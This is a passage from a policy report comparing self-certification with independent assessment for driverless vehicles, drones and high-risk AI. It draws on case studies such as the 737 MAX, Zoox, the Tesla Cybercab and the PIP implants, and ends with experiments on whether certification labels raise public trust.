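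In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global requirements for driverless vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises them as a safety management system, validation by simulation, track and road testing, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. The forum adopted them in two legal forms, UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation. Countries that apply UN Regulation 185 recognise one another's type approvals. Under the global technical regulation, a country can use either type approval or self-certification, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains.

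The United States voted for the global technical regulation. The treaty behind it requires a country that votes in favour to start its domestic procedure for adopting the rules, but the country can still decide against them. If the United States adopts them with self-certification, two shuttle makers could write identical safety cases, and a German authority would examine one before sale while the maker selling in the United States kept the other in its own files.

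Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Act requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or tired. A company must also take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations.

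The Act does not require an independent assessor's report for authorisation, so much will depend on the detailed regulations. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The Act also strengthens outside control by making it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information, with a more serious offence if someone dies or suffers serious injury. In the calculation from the earlier section, this raises the penalty for a false pass when the maker does the reporting. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame.

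### Drones and the SORA method

Drone regulators choose between self-certification and outside assessment according to the risk of the flight. Under the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), they require stronger evidence as that risk increases. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, a group of aviation regulators, developed the method, and European authorities use it for flights risky enough to need permission but not the full certification required of an airliner.

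The applicant works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures such as a parachute can lower this class. The applicant then works out an air risk class from the chance of meeting other aircraft. A table combines the two into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, from I to VI. The SAIL determines how rigorously the applicant must meet each safety objective on a list that includes competent crew, proper maintenance and a reliable design.

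For each objective, SORA separates integrity, which is how much safety a measure provides, from assurance, which is how well the applicant can prove it. At low assurance, the applicant only declares that it has met the objective. At medium, it supplies supporting evidence, such as test results. At high, a competent third party validates the claim. The lower of the two grades counts, so an excellent design backed only by a declaration still scores low.

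Suppose a hospital uses a delivery drone two and a half metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres per second, in quiet airspace and without a parachute. In version 2.5 of the method, the proof it needs that the drone's design is safe and reliable changes with the route:

| Route | People per square kilometre | Ground risk class | SAIL | Proof of a reliable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-off land | No outsiders | 1 | II | None specified |
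| Farmland | 20 | 4 | III | Declaration |
| Villages | 300 | 5 | IV | Supporting evidence |
| Suburb | 2,000 | 6 | V | Validation by a third party |

In all four cases, the national authority still decides whether to authorise the operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies the drone's design at SAIL V and VI.

This puts scarce assessors where an error would hurt the most people, and lets a developer gain experience over empty land before paying for validation. But a small change in population can change the requirements. The farmland drone would need supporting evidence instead of a declaration if the population rose from 49 people per square kilometre to 51. The applicant makes the initial classification, so the authority has to check the population figures as well as the drone. The risk classes also ignore how complicated the planner is. A drone steered by a neural network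 and one following fixed waypoints can get the same SAIL over the same fields, because the method assumes that the consequences of a failure matter more than its cause. As a safeguard, SORA has separate containment requirements, which get stricter if the neighbouring land is more crowded. A monitor that enforces a virtual fence is one way to meet them.

### AI systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also sorts systems by use. A system that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses creditworthiness counts as high-risk, but its maker can use "internal control", in which it checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, declares that the system conforms, and keeps the records for the authorities. No outsider examines the system before sale. The same applies to high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration,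 apart from biometrics.

For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the maker can use internal control only if it has followed recognised European standards or specifications in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated. AI that is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing procedure, which may or may not involve a notified body. Vehicles and aircraft stay mostly under their own approval laws, so the AI Act adds little to what the shuttle's maker must already do.

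The legislators let makers assess their own hiring software because outside certifiers lacked experience, not because they considered biased software harmless. In the Act's preamble, they say that outside assessment should have a narrow scope at first because product certifiers have limited experience with these kinds of risk. That reason would weaken as certifiers gained experience, and they will have more time to do so because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties. The duties now apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July, days before the first deadline.

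General-purpose models have separate rules that the amendment did not postpone in this way. Makers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but need no approval before release. Those that sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to using independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can find nobody qualified. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine its maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As with NHTSA, the maker checks its own product first and the regulator can investigate later, but the Commission can evaluate a model without waiting for a crash or other report of harm.

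In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. A maker that expects the government to block a release will find a voluntary test hard to decline. Makers also could not know what they had to prove, because by early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Under the car standards, an American maker knows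 the test in advance and nobody reviews the result before sale.

### Comparing results between regimes

Robotaxi records do not yet show whether vehicles crash less where an outsider approves them first. Ibrahim, in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, reports Waymo's own analysis of 271 million driverless miles, which found 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers have over comparable distances. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. Both findings compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, so they do not directly measure the effect of permits. Waymo drives in Georgia, Arizona, Texas and California, which cover all three groups that Ahsan and colleagues describe, and it may well apply the same internal standards everywhere.

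The effect of different roads could easily be mistaken for the effect of different laws. Suppose identical vehicles crash three times per million miles on city streets and once per million on motorways. If city streets account for 80 per cent of the driving in a permit state and 20 per cent in a self-certification state, the permit state will record 2.6 crashes per million miles and the other 1.4. The permit would appear to have nearly doubled the crash rate, although the whole difference comes from the roads.

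Reporting rules can distort the comparison in the same direction. Pennsylvania requires crashes to be reported within six hours, while Georgia and North Carolina have no reporting rule specific to automated vehicles. States that require more reporting will tend to record more crashes. Federal reporting applies in every state, but it counts crashes without counting miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from those reports alone. H.R. 7390 would require quarterly mileage reports for at least the first five years, which might be its most useful provision for this comparison.

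Serious crashes are harder to hide but too rare to compare quickly. If vehicles had two serious crashes per 100 million miles under one regime and three under another, researchers would need almost 4 billion miles under each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Waymo has recorded less than a tenth of that distance without a human driver.

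A change in one place's rules gives a better comparison, because the roads stay the same. Texas introduced its authorisation requirement in September 2025, so researchers could compare the same cities before and after. They would have to avoid federal crash reports, because NHTSA changed what companies must report in June of that year, but they might be able to use insurance claims. The software would also have improved in the meantime, so to estimate the law's effect they would need to compare the Texas cities with cities in other states that have the same fleets and no new law.

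Even a good study of that kind would cover only the companies that were admitted. A strict regime may work mainly by keeping weak systems off the road, where their crashes would have been recorded. It can also do harm that crash records don't show, because passengers who cannot take a robotaxi usually travel with a human driver. If the insurers' figure holds, keeping out a company as safe as Waymo leaves people with about five times as many injury crashes over the same miles. If the applicant drives as badly as Autoware did in simulation, keeping it out prevents far more crashes than it causes. The value of prior approval therefore depends on how much applicants differ in safety and whether the assessor can identify the safer ones.

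## Cases from aircraft, cars and trucks

Crash rates cannot yet show whether strict certification works better than lenient certification. Records of individual certifications are more informative about what the checkers examined and overlooked. Three cases here involve self-driving vehicles. The others come from aviation, trucking and medical devices, where people have had longer to find out whether a product deserved its certificate.

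| Case | Subject of the judgement | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2017 | The design | The US regulator, relying largely on Boeing staff | They missed a flaw that contributed to two crashes |
| Boeing 737 MAX and 787, since 2019 | Each finished aircraft | The regulator, then Boeing staff again | Both had similar findings when they took turns |
| Zoox robotaxi, 2022 | Compliance with equipment standards | Zoox | The regulator later found apparent violations |
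| Tesla Cybercab, 2026 | Compliance with equipment standards | Tesla | The regulator is still investigating |
| Truck logging devices | Compliance with technical rules | The sellers | Sellers registered devices that broke the rules |
| Aurora's driverless trucks | The safety case | Edge Case, an outside firm | Favourable |
| PIP breast implants | The maker's quality system and design documents | TÜV Rheinland, an outside certifier | It missed a long-running fraud |

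### The 737 MAX's automatic trim function

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. At steep nose-up angles, the engine housings produced lift ahead of the wing, so the control column would have become easier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall. American rules require it to become harder to pull. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the nose was too high, MCAS brought it down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

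MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the side of the nose that measures the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. The 737 MAX has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. The original design also required a high g-force reading before MCAS would act, and it let MCAS move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended the function to low speeds, where g-forces are normal, so it dropped the g-force condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed. After these changes, one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots had trimmed the nose back up.

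On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft then dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and 157 people died. Within days, regulators around the world had grounded the model.

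### Design findings by Boeing's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The certificate requires many findings that the design meets particular rules. Under delegated certification, a unit of Boeing employees makes many of these findings for the FAA. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to this unit.

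Aviation engineers grade failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rules do not allow any single fault to cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. That grade allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. But most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of their training and manuals.

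Boeing had evidence against its assumption. The House transport committee's final report, published in September 2020, revealed that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee also published a 2015 email in which a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing knew its system better than the regulator did, as the usual case for self-certification assumes, but it didn't act on what it knew or pass it on.

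In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities convened by the FAA concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. Boeing had described the function in fragments across several documents, so nobody evaluated it as a whole. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who made findings for the FAA.

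In a report written by its Democratic majority, the House committee blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment by Boeing, and the conflict of interest that arises when a company's employees represent its regulator. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later cited the report's phrase "culture of concealment" in *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024).

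Delegation was one of several causes. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on one sensor and the assumption about pilots, as well as a badly calibrated replacement sensor and incomplete maintenance records. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault and regained control by switching off the electric trim. When Ethiopian investigators published their final report in 2022, American and French investigators accepted that MCAS had played a major part but objected that the report said too little about the crew's actions.

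The FAA also might not have made a better decision with full information. After the Lion Air crash, the agency estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a false activation and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian crash happened about three months after that estimate.

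The revised MCAS compares both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. A month later, Congress limited what the FAA may delegate. According to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), the FAA must now check every assumption about human behaviour before it delegates certification tasks for safety-critical design features to Boeing. That includes assumptions about pilots' reaction time, where the earlier mistake was made.

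Congress also required an expert panel to review delegation. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing. Cantwell's letter quotes the panel's finding that Boeing's arrangement "still allows opportunities for retaliation" against the employees who make findings for the FAA. It also cites 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the agency. That count is hard to interpret, because a company will also record more complaints when its employees feel safer complaining.

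### Signing for individual aircraft

A type certificate covers the design, but each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Issuing this certificate is the last step in production, and Boeing staff used to do it for the FAA too. FAA (2026) states that the agency took back the job for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. Stricter checks at this stage would not have caught the flaw in MCAS, because MCAS on the aircraft that crashed matched the approved design.

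FAA oversight officials asked their superiors in August 2023 to return this authority to Boeing, citing a steady improvement in quality. According to Cantwell's letter, the inspector general later found that the FAA's data showed a decline. In January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had left out the bolts that held the panel in place. The FAA was issuing the certificates for new 737 MAXs at the time, so outside certification did not prevent this fault either. Cabin wall panels hide those bolts by the end of production.

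The FAA then sent about 35 people to examine 737 MAX production for six weeks. According to the Senate memorandum, they alleged 97 violations at Boeing and 21 at its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing had about 48 hours' notice of the audit, compared with the usual one to two weeks. Senate staff also found that Boeing let employees in some workshops inspect the quality of their own work, which the FAA acknowledged appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest.

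In a Boeing survey of about 2,100 production staff in May 2024, only 47 per cent responded favourably to the statement that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards, though some of the rest may have given neutral answers. Routine outside audits had been finding faults for years, but the same kinds of fault kept coming back. The FAA audits the 737 factory at least 18 times a year, and a retired FAA manager told crash investigators that an inspector could find violations in any Boeing factory.

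From 29 September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, production quality findings from the two were comparable, and from 20 July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue the certificates for all new 737 MAXs and 787s. The FAA argues that its inspectors will be more useful earlier in production. The 737 MAX door plug that blew out in 2024 supports this, because an inspector could have seen that its bolts were missing before other workers covered the area.

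Alternating weeks made for a fairly good comparison because the FAA and Boeing judged the same factories' work over the same months. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, they should have reported fewer problems. But the FAA published no counts, and Boeing knew that the results would affect whether it regained the authority. Rare faults would also be hard to detect this way. Suppose each side signed for 200 aircraft and 1 aircraft in 200 had a serious fault that only a strict inspector would notice. There would be a 37 per cent chance that the FAA inspected no such aircraft, and the comparison would then show no difference even if Boeing's inspectors were too lenient to catch the fault.

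### Zoox and the Tesla Cybercab

Two robotaxi makers have certified vehicles without steering wheels or pedals under the federal equipment standards. Zoox announced in July 2022 that its vehicle met every applicable standard. NHTSA (2025) describes the company as an outlier for certifying the vehicle itself instead of seeking an exemption. The agency ordered Zoox to explain its reasoning, opened an investigation in March 2023 and inspected two of the vehicles. In December 2024, it reported "multiple apparent noncompliances" with the standards.

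Zoox then applied for an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles. NHTSA granted it in August 2025 on several conditions, including that Zoox cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied. NHTSA closed the investigation, which had covered 64 vehicles, without issuing a penalty.

A second exemption, for commercial service, runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, according to NHTSA (2026). It waives parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, wipers and rear visibility, on the basis that the vehicles are equally safe overall. The limit is 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* reports that Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public. Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate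 stops, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption.

Tesla has taken the route that Zoox abandoned. On 3 September 2026 it put a small number of its two-seat Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, after telling NHTSA that it had certified them. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The investigation is an audit query, which examines the data and process behind a certification, and opening one is not a finding of fault.

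The dispute is partly about what the standards mean. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control for the main brakes, and the Cybercab has no pedal. Tesla could argue that such a rule does not apply to a car without driver controls. NHTSA has asked which standards Tesla considers inapplicable. It has also asked whether the company installed temporary driver controls to certify the car, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026).

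These questions come from a formal order of 10 September that contains 21 requests. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that Tesla had to respond under oath and faces penalties of up to $139 million if it does not answer fully and truthfully. The order also cites the law that bars a maker from certifying a vehicle if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. Lambert thinks NHTSA suspects that Tesla cannot defend its certification, but the agency has not said so.

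Tesla has a strong commercial reason to avoid an exemption. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that an exemption would limit production, while Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, plans to build Cybercabs by the millions. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading, other makers of vehicles without controls will have less reason to ask permission. The question may become unimportant if NHTSA drops the brake-pedal rule for such vehicles, as it has proposed. But NHTSA says the existing standards remain in force until it changes them.

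Tesla submitted its answers to NHTSA by an extended deadline of 30 October and asked the agency to keep the whole response confidential. According to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, the only substantial public document is a 30-page guide for emergency crews, which does not explain how Tesla certified the car. Outside engineers therefore cannot check Tesla's reasoning. In late November, the investigation was still open, and NHTSA had not said that the Cybercab broke any standard.

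Tesla began taking orders from invited private buyers on 13 November, with the first deliveries due in December. International Business Times Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026) reports about 573 Cybercabs on the road in Austin and no major incidents in more than two months. That is weak evidence of safety without the number of miles driven, especially as the cars do not operate late at night. The fleet is about nine times as large as the one in the Zoox investigation, which took more than two years. If NHTSA works at the same pace and finds a violation, thousands of vehicles may need correcting by then.

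Tesla and Zoox both certified their own vehicles at first, and Zoox sought permission only after inspectors had examined its vehicles. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, contrasts Tesla's self-certification with Zoox's request for permission, but the companies differ less in their initial choice than in how far NHTSA's checks have progressed.

Neither process has established how well the vehicles drive. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Reuters that Zoox's equipment exceeded the performance the standards require, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would operate appropriately. In the month of the approval, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because their software might not detect heavy smoke, a problem that compliance with every equipment standard would not have revealed.

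### Truck logging devices

American truck drivers may drive only a limited number of hours, and since December 2017 most have had to record their hours with an electronic logging device connected to the engine. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, let sellers certify their own devices and put them on an official register. It has since announced a complete overhaul of this process. According to an opinion piece in Land Line, the agency admitted that self-certification had made it easy to register devices that broke the rules and to re-register devices that the agency had revoked.

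The agency had a similar problem with schools that train new truck drivers, which could also certify themselves. It recently removed about 550 schools for using unqualified instructors, using fake addresses or failing to teach drivers properly about hazardous cargo. Its head, Derek Barrs, told the magazine that self-certification leads to a lack of oversight.

Land Line's publisher is the truckers' association that opposes self-certification of driverless trucks. Barrs's admission is better evidence than the association's opinion because it concerns his own agency, although he took over in 2025 and was criticising a choice his predecessors had made. The article does not give the share of registered devices that broke the rules, so the failure could have involved a few persistent sellers or much of the market.

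The sellers also differ from car makers. A haulage company that wants its drivers to exceed the legal hours may prefer a device that is easy to falsify, while robotaxi passengers have no such reason to want a dangerous car. A small seller can also return under a new name after the agency removes its device, which Tesla could hardly do. The episode is probably a better guide to software agents from thousands of small developers, some of whose customers would like an agent that ignores the rules, than to robotaxis.

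### Edge Case's review of Aurora

In 2026 Edge Case, an engineering firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, reviewed the safety case of Aurora Innovation, which operates driverless trucks in Texas. *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that the review took three months. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case and a representative sample of the evidence, and compared the documentation with NHTSA's guidance and industry standards, including UL 4600 and ISO 26262.

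The companies announced that Edge Case had found the safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". These judgements about the argument and its upkeep support Aurora's claim that its trucks are safe, but they are not a separate measurement of how the trucks drive. The announced conclusion mentioned no weaknesses, so the public cannot tell whether the reviewers found faults that Aurora then corrected.

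Reviewing a sample is reasonable when a case may cite thousands of tests and analyses, but it can miss isolated errors. Suppose a case rests on 1,000 pieces of evidence and the reviewers choose 100 at random. If 10 pieces are seriously flawed, there is a 35 per cent chance that the sample contains none of them. If only one is flawed, the chance of missing it is 90 per cent. Reviewers can improve these odds by choosing the evidence that matters most, such as the tests of emergency braking.

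Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora disclosed this and said that Urmson had no part in selecting the project, reviewing the findings or influencing them. If true, this rules out direct interference. But the reviewers presumably knew that a director of their own firm ran the company they were assessing, and a board can normally replace the firm's chief executive. It is therefore hard to be confident that the review was independent in Koopman's sense.

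The shared director does not mean that the review was wrong. Edge Case may have been thorough, and its reputation would suffer if Aurora's trucks proved dangerous. A similar verdict would deserve more trust if it came from a firm with no shared director that reviewed the same evidence, including the parts outside the first sample. Voluntary reviews like this one are also subject to selection bias, because companies that expect to do well are more likely to commission them, and a company that received a bad report would have little reason to announce it.

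### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

An outside certificate can also fail completely. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. Because implants were high-risk medical devices, European law did not let PIP certify them alone. It needed a notified body, the same kind of outside assessor that the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric systems. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, which approved its quality system and examined its design documents.

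PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in those documents. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the implants themselves or PIP's business records, which could have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved gel. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling employees to hide the industrial silicone from the inspectors.

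The US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about how it made its saline-filled implants. French surgeons later reported an unusual number of ruptures. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medical regulator found the industrial silicone, and France withdrew the implants from sale. By then about 300,000 women around the world had received them. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013.

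TÜV Rheinland argued that it was also a victim of the fraud and that its job had been to assess the quality system, not to test implants. The EU's Court of Justice partly agreed in 2017. It held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim against the certifier, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU rules now require notified bodies to make surprise visits and test samples of high-risk devices.

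PIP chose and paid its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system, but nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew about the fraud or ignored it to keep a client. The certifier's methods are enough to explain the failure, since an independently paid certifier that read the same documents and announced its visits could have missed the fraud too. Surprise inspections and samples taken from the production line would have made the fraud much harder to hide.

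The equivalent fraud for an autonomous system would be to give the assessor one version of the software and sell another. An assessor could detect this by buying a vehicle anonymously and comparing its software with the approved copy.

### What selected cases can prove

A single case can disprove a general claim, such as that outside certification guarantees a safe product (PIP) or that a developer's better knowledge of its system guarantees a better decision (the 737 MAX). Detailed investigations can also show how a failure happened, which helps in designing checks. Investigators traced the missed flaw in MCAS to an assumption about pilots, so Congress could require the FAA to verify such assumptions.

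These cases cannot show which arrangement fails more often. Suppose outside assessors approve 1,000 products and 10 prove dangerous, while makers certify 100 products themselves and 5 prove dangerous. A list of scandals would contain twice as many failures by outside assessors, even though a self-certified product was five times as likely to be dangerous. To compare the two, researchers would need to know how many products were approved under each arrangement and how risky those products were to begin with.

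The best-known cases, such as the 737 MAX and PIP, are unusual. They became known because they harmed people, and investigators with legal powers could then obtain internal documents. When an assessor persuades a maker to fix a design before launch, there may be no public record. Cases of successful self-certification are just as hard to find, because a product that works as its maker promised is rarely investigated.

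Hindsight also makes the engineer's question about a single sensor look like an obvious warning, but a large project produces many such questions, and most do not point to a fatal flaw. The FAA's decision not to ground the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash makes it hard to say what would have happened under a different arrangement. If FAA engineers had made all the findings on MCAS themselves, they might have demanded a second sensor or accepted the same assumption about pilots.

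## Whether outside assurance raises public trust

Few passengers will read the shuttle's safety case. If an outside assessor approves it, most will find out from a sticker on the door or a line in the local paper, much as the public heard about Aurora's audit from the companies' own announcement. Supporters of outside assessment expect such news to reassure people. Colford, in *Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards*, predicts that regulators and consumers "will place more confidence in third-party validation". The article cites no test of this prediction, and Colford works for Applied Intuition, which makes simulation software for self-driving vehicles.

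Liu and colleagues make a similar argument for their Michigan driving tests. They cite a survey in which only 13 per cent of US drivers trusted riding in a self-driving vehicle, and conclude that the public needs unbiased, rigorous and open safety evaluations. The survey figure is not evidence that an independent test would raise trust.

### How much confidence a label justifies

Trust is what people believe about a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that belief. If people trust the shuttle too little, they drive to the hospital instead, even if the shuttle is safer. If they trust it too much, they step off the kerb in front of it, assuming it will stop. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Basel, Scharowski therefore aims for people to trust and distrust a system as much as its trustworthiness warrants.

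An independent check could connect passengers' trust in a shuttle to its safety. Passengers cannot examine the planner themselves, but they may trust an assessor who has examined the shuttle. This works only if the assessor's label separates safe systems from unsafe ones.

Suppose makers offer 100 shuttle designs and 80 of them are safe. A passenger who knows only this should be 80 per cent confident that any one design is safe. A safety label should change that figure by very different amounts, depending on who awards it.

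| Who awards the label | Safe designs with a label | Unsafe designs with a label | Justified confidence in a labelled design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every maker labels its own design | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| A lax outside assessor | 80 | 16 | 83% |
| A careful outside assessor | 76 | 4 | 95% |

The figures are invented, and real makers would probably not release some of their worst designs. But a passenger who sees only the sticker cannot tell which row applies.

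### Experiments with labels

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reported the first sizeable test of such labels for AI. The researchers surveyed 302 Swiss adults, matched to the census by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss foundation's label that requires an outside audit against 35 criteria, and asked for the ratings again.

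With the label, people's trust in AI rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses, such as a diagnosis or a job application, and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes uses, such as a playlist or a route. Their willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points respectively. They still trusted labelled AI in high-stakes uses less than unlabelled AI in low-stakes ones.

Everyone in the study saw the label, so there was no comparison group that rated the systems twice without seeing it. Some people may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected. The foundation behind the label paid for part of the survey, although the researchers say it had no role in the design or analysis.

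A stronger design assigns people at random to see a label or not. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, and a label raised trust in each. The first two used 128 and 232 people, mostly young and recruited through social media and direct messages. The third used 846 people who roughly matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each of them rated two fictional AI systems, and about half saw a label on one of the two. The researchers described the label as an award from a specialist foundation whose panel of experts had checked the system.

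| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | People who saw one labelled system | People who saw no labelled system |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the first system's competence (labelled for one group only) | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Intention to use the first system | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Belief in the second system's competence (never labelled) | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Intention to use the second system | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label raised belief in the first system's competence by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. It also lowered ratings of the unlabelled system beside it. Unlike the Swiss survey, this experiment found no difference between high and low stakes.

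Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found no increase in trust from outside assurance. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest as much of it as they liked. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second group's AI adviser had a certificate from TÜV, which is best known for checking cars, and a third group's had a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The fourth group had a human adviser.

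On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.16 for the AI with no information, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the proven one. The sums people handed over did not differ significantly either. Any increase in trust from the certificate was at most about an eighth of a standard deviation, at 95 per cent confidence, as estimated from the published averages and spreads. The British result is five times that, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies.

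Tausch and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the certificate, or that imaginary money gave them too little reason to care. The second explanation is unconvincing, because the other experiments were imaginary too. The wording may matter more. Tausch and colleagues told people that TÜV had checked FinBot, the AI adviser, against standards for its work, but that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". The British participants read that experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, with no such warning. If the warning made the difference, accurately describing a certificate's limits may make it much less reassuring. Neither study varied the warning alone, so this remains a guess.

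Another possibility is that a label raises trust only when people trust whoever awards it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally did not change trust in AI systems, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also describes the evidence on labels as mixed, and mentions the theory that they help most with systems that people already find moderately trustworthy. That theory does not easily explain the German result, since trust in the unlabelled adviser was in the middle of the scale.

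### Trust after using the system

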